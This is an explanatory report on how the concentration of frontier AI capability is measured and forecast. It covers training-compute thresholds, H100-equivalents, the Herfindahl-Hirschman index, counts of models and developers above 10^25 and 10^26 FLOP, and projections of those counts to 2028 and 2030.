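# Measuring and forecasting how concentrated frontier AI capability will be

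## What concentration of frontier AI capability means

The concentration of frontier AI capability is the degree to which only a small number of companies or countries can build the most capable AI systems. At one extreme, a single developer could train such systems and everyone else would buy access from it or do without. At the other, dozens of organisations in many countries could each train one independently. Brandt and Segal used nearly the same scale in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of foreign-policy experts conducted between April and June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Their scale ran from two to three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens.

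Regulators use measurements of concentration to decide which models should trigger legal duties and how many companies a rule will cover. Governments planning export controls on chips want to know how much computing power a rival would have with and without the controls. Analysts of international politics ask whether one, two or many actors will matter in any bargain over AI. These users do not all need the same number, and many published figures disagree because they measure different things under the same name.

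### The frontier

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached by a given date. The models at the frontier change as it moves. An actor, the unit being counted, is either a developer (a company or laboratory that trains models) or a country.

Definitions of "frontier AI" differ on how close to the best a model must be, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which reviews existing definitions, concludes that none is agreed. The narrowest, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), counts a model as frontier only if it scores higher than every earlier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Under that rule, only one developer holds the record at any time, even if another is close behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier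 Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a model to outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These one-year margins allow several developers to qualify at once, even if none of the others has caught up with the leader.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser definition, "particularly capable general-purpose AI". All these definitions are based on capability, as is the one in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rejects any fixed amount of computation as a boundary. California's Senate Bill 53 instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A model above that threshold keeps the legal label even after much better models exist.

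### Training compute and AI chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second would take 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP.

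Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that compute is a popular measure because it correlates with capability and is easy to quantify. But that correlation has weakened. Early rules were based on the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns patterns from data. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that two other uses of compute have since become more important: reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good outputs, and the extra computation a model can spend on each answer once it is in use. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore differ considerably in capability.

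The operations run on AI chips, which are processors that perform enormous numbers of operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose databases supply much of the public evidence on this subject. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66 per cent of the computing capacity, so counting chips alone would understate its position.

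To get round this, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e when the database opened.

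The conversion uses chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. One weakness is that it assumes calculations with 8-bit numbers, though chips can also use shorter or longer ones. Epoch AI expects this choice to matter little in most cases, because halving the length usually doubles the speed. But the choice does affect a comparison if the chips on one side gain more from the shorter format. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that with no chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's share of the AI compute produced in 2026. That range is due entirely to whether one counts 4-bit or 8-bit performance for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Another weakness is that operations per second leave out much of what makes a chip useful for a particular job. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to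 run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

### Open-weight models

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues distinguish open-weight from open-source models, which also require releasing things like the training data and code, under terms that let people freely use, study, change and share the model.

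Open weights complicate any account of concentration because they spread the use of a capability without spreading the ability to create it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among the benefits of open weights, and adds that some models might concentrate a large amount of power if their developers kept the weights closed. Both points are about who can use a model. A ministry that downloads a strong model can run it, given enough chips, and adapt it, but still cannot train the next one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", blurs the line between using and creating a capability, because access to someone else's model helps a developer build its own.

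### Unit, quantity and cut-off

Behind every figure on concentration there are three choices: the unit, the quantity and the cut-off.

Concentration can be measured across models, developers or countries. There are more models than developers, since one developer often releases several in a year. Figures for companies and countries are easy to confuse when the percentages are close. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American cloud and data-centre companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The first figure is based on who owns the chips and the second on where they are located.

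The capability being measured may be compute, demonstrated capability, or access to a model that someone else built. Compute is an input, and having a lot of it does not guarantee a leading model. Because laboratories rent chips from cloud companies, the chips a company owns can differ from the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the two. Demonstrated capability is what a model achieves on tests. Access is broader than either, and a country can score well on it without any developers of its own.

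A cut-off can be a fixed amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It can also be relative and move with the frontier, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Capability thresholds can be fixed or relative too. One can count the developers that have passed a given score, or those within a certain number of months of the leader.

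### Shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number

When a quantity divides into shares, the simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the k largest actors. If five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a stock of chips, the top-one share is 30 per cent and the top-three share is 75 per cent. Kumar and Manning use a top-one share to measure how much of a year's training compute went into the largest single model. Among the notable models in Epoch AI's database, this share was 46 per cent in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, and 15 per cent in 2022, for Google's Minerva. At a share of 50 per cent, the year's compute is enough for at most two training runs of that size, and at 5 per cent, twenty.

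A top-three share is easy to read but does not show how the three developers divide it. The share is 75 per cent if four developers hold a quarter each, but also if one holds 65 per cent, two hold 5 per cent each and twenty-five hold 1 per cent each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every share. US competition authorities use it to assess mergers, and the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squared percentage shares:

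HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the five developers that is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one actor holds everything, and it is near zero when many actors each hold a tiny share. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the developer with 30 per cent adds nine times as much to the index as the one with 10 per cent, although its share is only three times as large. The Department of Justice treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is a convention of merger policy, and in the 2010 guidelines it was 2,500, which would have put the same five developers below it.

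The effective number of actors is a more intuitive form of the index. It is one divided by the index, with shares written as fractions. The five unequal developers have an index of 0.225 and an effective number of about 4.4, so they are as concentrated as 4.4 equal developers would be. Four developers with a quarter each have an effective number of exactly 4. The case with the giant has 28 developers, but its index of 4,300, or 0.43 with fractional shares, gives an effective number of 2.3.

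Grouping developers by country either raises the index or leaves it unchanged, for the same reason that a merger raises it. In an example from ProMarket (2024), a merger between two firms with 15 and 10 per cent raises the index from 1,800 to 2,100, because the square of 25 is 300 more than the squares of 15 and 10 together. If developers with 30, 20 and 10 per cent are in one country and those with 25 and 15 per cent are in another, the countries hold 60 and 40 per cent. No chips have changed owners, but the index is now 5,200, and 4.4 effective developers have become 1.9 effective countries.

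Real data show the same jump. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of around 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that sample and American organisations 68. Those two countries' shares alone give an index of about 4,040, or at most 2.5 effective countries. However, these are shares of releases, so a developer that publishes ten middling models counts for more than one that publishes a single outstanding model. Counting 164 models as "frontier" in one year is also generous. Akimitsu's index for usage, based on a platform that routes requests to many providers' models, was 1,149 in July 2026, or nearly 9 effective providers.

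The meaning of a concentration index depends on what its shares measure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates 27.6 effective actors for AI models from 1,204 organisations, but it uses shares of business relationships. According to the paper, shares of revenue would probably show more concentration.

Concentration of capability can't be calculated by squaring shares, because a model can have a score but no developer holds a percentage of the world's capability. Analysts instead measure the lag, which is the time between a leader first reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. Or they count near-frontier developers, those whose best model lags the leader by no more than a stated number of months.

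### More actors above the line, and a leader further ahead

Measured concentration can depend heavily on the cut-off. In a hypothetical case, five developers each do one large training run in year 1 and another in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 100 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Developer B | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Developer C | 0.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Developer D | 0.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
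| Developer E | 0.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Developers above 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 5 |
| Developers at or above one tenth of the largest run | 4 | 1 |
| A's compute as a multiple of B's | 2 | 11 |
| Effective number of developers, by training compute | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Developer A's compute has grown 25-fold, and each follower's has grown at least 4.5-fold. All five developers are now above the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, up from two, but only A is above the relative threshold. The number of frontier developers has therefore either grown from two to five or shrunk to one, depending on which threshold is used.

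Kumar and Manning's two projections diverge less sharply. Their median count of models above 10^25 FLOP more than triples between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, while the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at 14 to 16. They think a regulator's choice between the two measures should depend on whether a model's risks come from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

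## Counting models and developers above a training-compute threshold

The simplest way to count frontier models is to list every model above a fixed threshold of training compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP because AI regulations use these numbers. Grouping the models by developer and by country then gives a rough idea of how many actors can train at that scale.

### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and mitigate that risk. This threshold applies to cumulative training compute (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate other models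 as posing systemic risk, so the number of models with these extra duties may differ from the number above 10^25 FLOP.

According to EUbusiness, the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Providers must notify the EU's AI Office of any systemic-risk model without delay. Regulators may therefore know the training compute of models for which everyone else has only estimates.

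In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed none that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, one month before xAI released the first model that Epoch AI believes exceeded the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold.

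### Estimating compute that a developer has not published

Some developers publish their training compute. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes three methods.

The method Epoch AI prefers is to count the operations. It needs the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a word or part of a word. For most language models, the compute is approximately

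C = 6 × N × D

Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. Each additional pass through the data adds the same amount of compute again. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active parameters count.

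One can also work out compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent utilisation and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from second-hand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

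If neither a model's size nor its hardware is public, Epoch AI infers its compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute typical of the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. The method also systematically overestimates the compute of newer models, because better training methods let them reach a given score with less. Epoch AI reduced this bias by fitting the curves only to relatively efficient models, and it did not apply the method to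 Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others.

When a model's training compute is inferred from its benchmark scores, a developer can make the list because its model scored well. The list is then partly a measure of capability and can't serve as independent evidence that compute and capability go together. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out when they study that relationship.

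### Confidence labels and inclusion rules

Each record in the database has a confidence label. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for a "Confident" record, a factor of 10 for a "Likely" one and a factor of about 30 for a "Speculative" one. These intervals are wide compared with the distance between the legal thresholds. The interval for a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP runs from 3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, to 3 × 10^26, which is above California's.

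The database had over 3,600 models in October 2026, but most published counts use one of three subsets:

- Notable models advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, have over 1,000 citations, had more than a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop or have historical importance.
- Large-scale models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.
- Frontier models were among the largest by training compute when they came out. In July 2026 this meant the top ten, but by October Epoch AI had narrowed it to the top five.

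The choice of subset matters most for smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. Coverage should be better for models trained with the most compute, because few developers keep their largest models secret.

Missing information has been a problem from the start. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which introduced the large-scale subset, describes a search of leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. The search confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found another 86 whose developers had published too little to tell whether the models exceeded that threshold.

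### Twelve developers in four countries

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The following table counts them by developer. Eight of the models have no numerical estimate, so the last column shows the largest available estimate for each developer.

| Developer | Country | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
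|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
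| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The 33 models came from 12 developers in four countries. American developers trained 26 of them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone trained 19. By share of models, the effective number of developers is 7.3 and the effective number of countries is 1.6.

Several of the 12 developers only just qualify. Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would remove Inflection AI, Nvidia, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, leaving eight developers in three countries. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because Epoch AI assumed that it took 10^25 FLOP, the amount reported for Inflection-2, since the newer model performed better. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 took 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.

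The count could also be too low. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thought were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it could not rule out that they were above the threshold.

Counting only the rows with Epoch AI's older "high-precision" label would be more misleading. It would leave nine models from seven developers, and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. All three can clearly train at this scale, but they publish too little for a precise estimate.

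A cumulative count never goes down. Inflection AI stays on the list even though Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The count also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI compiled the list. The number of developers that have trained, or are training, a model above 10^25 FLOP can therefore differ from the number that could train a competitive model today.

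The number of countries depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The tally above counts Google as American. Rahman and colleagues counted DeepMind's models as British until its merger with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational afterwards. Epoch AI assigns a later model, Gemini 3 Flash, to both the United Kingdom and the United States. Under that rule, the United Kingdom would be a fifth country in the tally.

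China's position is much stronger in counts with a lower bar for inclusion. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean, using Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026. That is three Chinese models for every five American ones, compared with four for every 26 on the 10^25 list. The periods differ, since the 10^25 list goes back to GPT-4 in 2023, but the bar clearly matters. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than any developer except OpenAI and Google, yet neither it nor DeepSeek had a model on the 10^25 list in the middle of that year.

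In mid-2025, only two models had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative, and Epoch AI's notes give a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. One or two developers were therefore above the threshold.

### Fewer published figures since 2025

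These tallies are more than a year old, and newer models are harder to add. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The 6 × N × D formula requires the number of parameters and tokens, and the hardware method requires the training time. Epoch AI does not infer training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

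In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Part of the shortfall may be real, since some developers turned to smaller models in 2025, but the lack of information about newer models probably explains much of it.

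Outsiders have guessed at the missing figures. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would add Google to the developers above 10^26. However, the estimate is based on the size of the chip clusters available in 2024, and neither company has confirmed the numbers.

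Even for a model as prominent as GPT-4.5, estimates of training compute fall on both sides of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from benchmarks. But tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, states that it took ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters. The target and the use of several clusters make the higher figure more plausible but don't confirm it. If that figure is right, OpenAI was also above 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and the count of developers above the threshold rises to two or three.

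### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Even with better figures, training compute would be an imperfect guide to capability, because the model with more compute isn't always the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 136 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 150. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train.

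The explanation is post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then used new reinforcement-learning techniques to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and these techniques made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

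OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models were better at coding.

OpenAI's overall use of compute probably didn't fall. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer can therefore use less compute for one model's final run while nearly doubling its total spending on research and development compute.

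xAI's models show the same weakness of the measure from the other side. Grok 3 had the largest known training run when it came out, but Epoch AI's *Grok 3* ranks it only sixth on the capabilities index among the models available at its release, which the page dates to 9 April 2025. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A very large training run is good evidence that a developer has the money and chips to compete. It is weaker evidence that the developer's model is among the best.

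Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and increasing it further would require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

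### What counts as one training run

Developers often build several products on one pre-trained base model. Epoch AI counts distinct training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that counted each released variant would get a higher number.

The rule is hard to apply to closed models. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 as separate models above 10^25 FLOP, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a base at least as capable as GPT-4o. If both started from GPT-4o itself, applying the rule strictly would reduce OpenAI's total from eight to six. The number of developers would remain 12, so it is more robust than the number of models.

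Reinforcement learning makes it less clear which compute counts as part of a training run. When post-training took 1 per cent of the compute, leaving it out barely changed an estimate. But if a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses 10^25 only when both are included. The EU's cumulative threshold would include both, whereas an outside estimate based on parameters and pre-training tokens would leave out the reinforcement learning.

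Training compute is harder to count when a developer uses a large model to generate synthetic data for training a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the smaller one 5 × 10^24, the smaller model's total would be half the EU threshold without the larger model's compute and more than five times the threshold with it.

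## Projecting threshold counts to 2028 and 2030

Two projections from 2025, by Kumar and Manning in April and Epoch AI in May, estimate how many models will pass the compute thresholds in later years. Both extend trends in Epoch AI's database of notable models, but they use different methods. Kumar and Manning's central estimate is 47 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, while Epoch AI's is 80.

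### How Epoch AI's projection works

Epoch AI's projection uses six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest training run in each future year: the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. The other three determine how many models there are and how far their compute falls below that of the largest run: the total number of notable models released each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of compute across models.

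The calculation begins with the largest run:

compute = investment × speed per dollar × duration

Investment here means the purchase price of the whole cluster, including servers, switches and cables. The leading clusters cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025. An Nvidia H100 with its share of the servers and networking costs $24,000 to $48,000. At the midpoint of $36,000, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about half its 16-bit peak, the cluster performs 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days of training. That is close to the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for xAI's Grok 3.

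Epoch AI's central assumptions are that speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year and that the longest runs lengthen by about 13 per cent a year. Frontier training compute had been growing 4.6-fold a year, so spending has to account for most of the growth by rising roughly threefold a year.

The next step is to estimate how far the other models fall below the largest one. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model lay above or below it. When these distances are scaled so that the largest run equals 1, their histogram has a few models near the top and many far below. Its shape varies over the years without a clear trend, and using the 2010 shape instead of the 2017 shape can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

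The histogram implies how many models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. Competition or access to chips could change that number, so Epoch AI sets it separately. It then reshapes the histogram to match by moving models up or down the scale while keeping the total and the largest run fixed. Finally, it draws the year's models at random from the reshaped histogram and counts those above the threshold.

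Suppose that a year has 60 notable models, 7 of them within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute. If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, only those 7 models are above 10^26 FLOP. If it takes 10^29 FLOP, the count above 10^26 includes every model within a factor of 1,000 of the largest.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Epoch AI ran the calculation for three scenarios, which differ in investment, the total number of models and the number near the largest run. The other three inputs are the same in all three, and their uncertainty appears only as an 80 per cent interval around each scenario.

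| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

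In the median scenario, recent trends continue. The total number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year, and the number of models near the largest training run grows by 11 per cent a year.

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters already under construction, investment levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at the frontier. The total number of models rises by three or four a year instead of by a fixed percentage. A straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential, but the exponential fits better if the data start in 2000. The gap between 68 and 162 models therefore depends on the choice of trend, and the historical data are not enough to decide between the two.

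In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy within a decade. The number of notable models with compute estimates had fallen slightly since 2021, but in this scenario Epoch AI assumes the whole decline reflects delayed reporting and extends the 25 per cent annual growth of 2010 to 2021. The 56 models near the largest run are 18 per cent of the total. Epoch AI chose that percentage mainly to match a July 2024 forecast by its own staff, whose 90th-percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

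At higher thresholds, the scenarios differ in timing as well as in number. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median, and 2029 in the conservative.

All these counts cover only notable models. At thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the full count could be at least four times higher. In the median scenario, the 10^26 threshold would be about that far below the frontier by 2030, so 235 is better read as a lower bound on the total number of models above the threshold under that scenario's assumptions.

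### Tests of the projection

Epoch AI tested each input by moving it from its low value to its high value while holding the others fixed. In the first years, the count above 10^26 depends heavily on how many models are near the largest run. By 2030 that input hardly matters, because the largest run is so far past 10^26 that most models above the threshold are much smaller than it. The spread of compute and the total number of models matter throughout. Investment matters less, and chip efficiency and run length matter least.

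The input that most directly describes concentration at the frontier therefore has almost no effect on the 2030 count. Even if we knew for certain that 235 models would exceed 10^26 by then, we could infer very little from that about how many would be competing at the frontier.

Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power these training runs. In the median scenario, a year's runs together use about five times the compute of the largest one. The first version of the scenarios needed too much electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. Training now takes about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to draw worldwide by 2030. The aggressive scenario still takes 700 gigawatts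 and as much as $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of world GDP. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

With the correction, the median scenario is less of a pure extrapolation than its description suggests. It goes from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, which is growth of a little over twofold a year, well below the threefold trend.

On 24 March 2025, 13 members of Epoch AI's staff forecast two inputs: investment in the largest run in 2028 and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. Each gave a median and 10th and 90th percentiles. The scenario paths roughly pass through the staff averages, so they match the judgement of people who know the data well. But the staff work together and draw on the same database, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

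Epoch AI ran a harder test, a back-test that used only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 with data only up to 2019, before GPT-3. These errors are modest for thresholds that dozens of models pass, but an error of five would be large at a threshold that only a handful pass. The back-test also used a simplified method that extended the trend in training compute directly instead of building it up from investment. It therefore did not test the spending assumptions, which differ more than thirtyfold across the 2030 scenarios.

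### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning started from the world's total AI compute and divided it among models. They fitted their parameters to 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's smaller models.

Kumar and Manning first projected how fast total compute would grow. Compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean for the *AI 2027* project put future growth in compute for all AI work at 3.4-fold a year. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a weighting they describe as subjective, and got 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40 per cent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

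To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used a regularity in the data:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest training run, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute spent on models of that size or smaller. In past years k was between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90 per cent of the compute, models in the next factor-of-ten band down get 9 per cent, and models in the band below that get 0.9 per cent.

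The simulation sets the size of the largest run by sampling its share of the year's training compute (the top-one share) from a range of 5 to 50 per cent. Finally, it draws models at random within each band until the band's compute runs out. The whole simulation was repeated 1,000 times.

The top-one share strongly affects the result. When k is 1, each band has a tenth of the compute of the band above it and its models are a tenth of the size, so every band has the same number of models. In Kumar and Manning's example, that number is about 56 if the largest run takes 5 per cent of the year's compute and about 5 if it takes 50 per cent.

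The projection assumes the top-one share, which is itself a measure of concentration. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scales, citing xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral AI as newcomers, so they gave low shares extra weight for 2025 to 2028. By then, Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft. Giving all shares between 5 and 50 per cent equal weight instead lowers the median count above 10^26 at the end of 2028 from 81 to 68.

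The table shows cumulative counts, with Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of the following year.

| End of year | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI median scenario, above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
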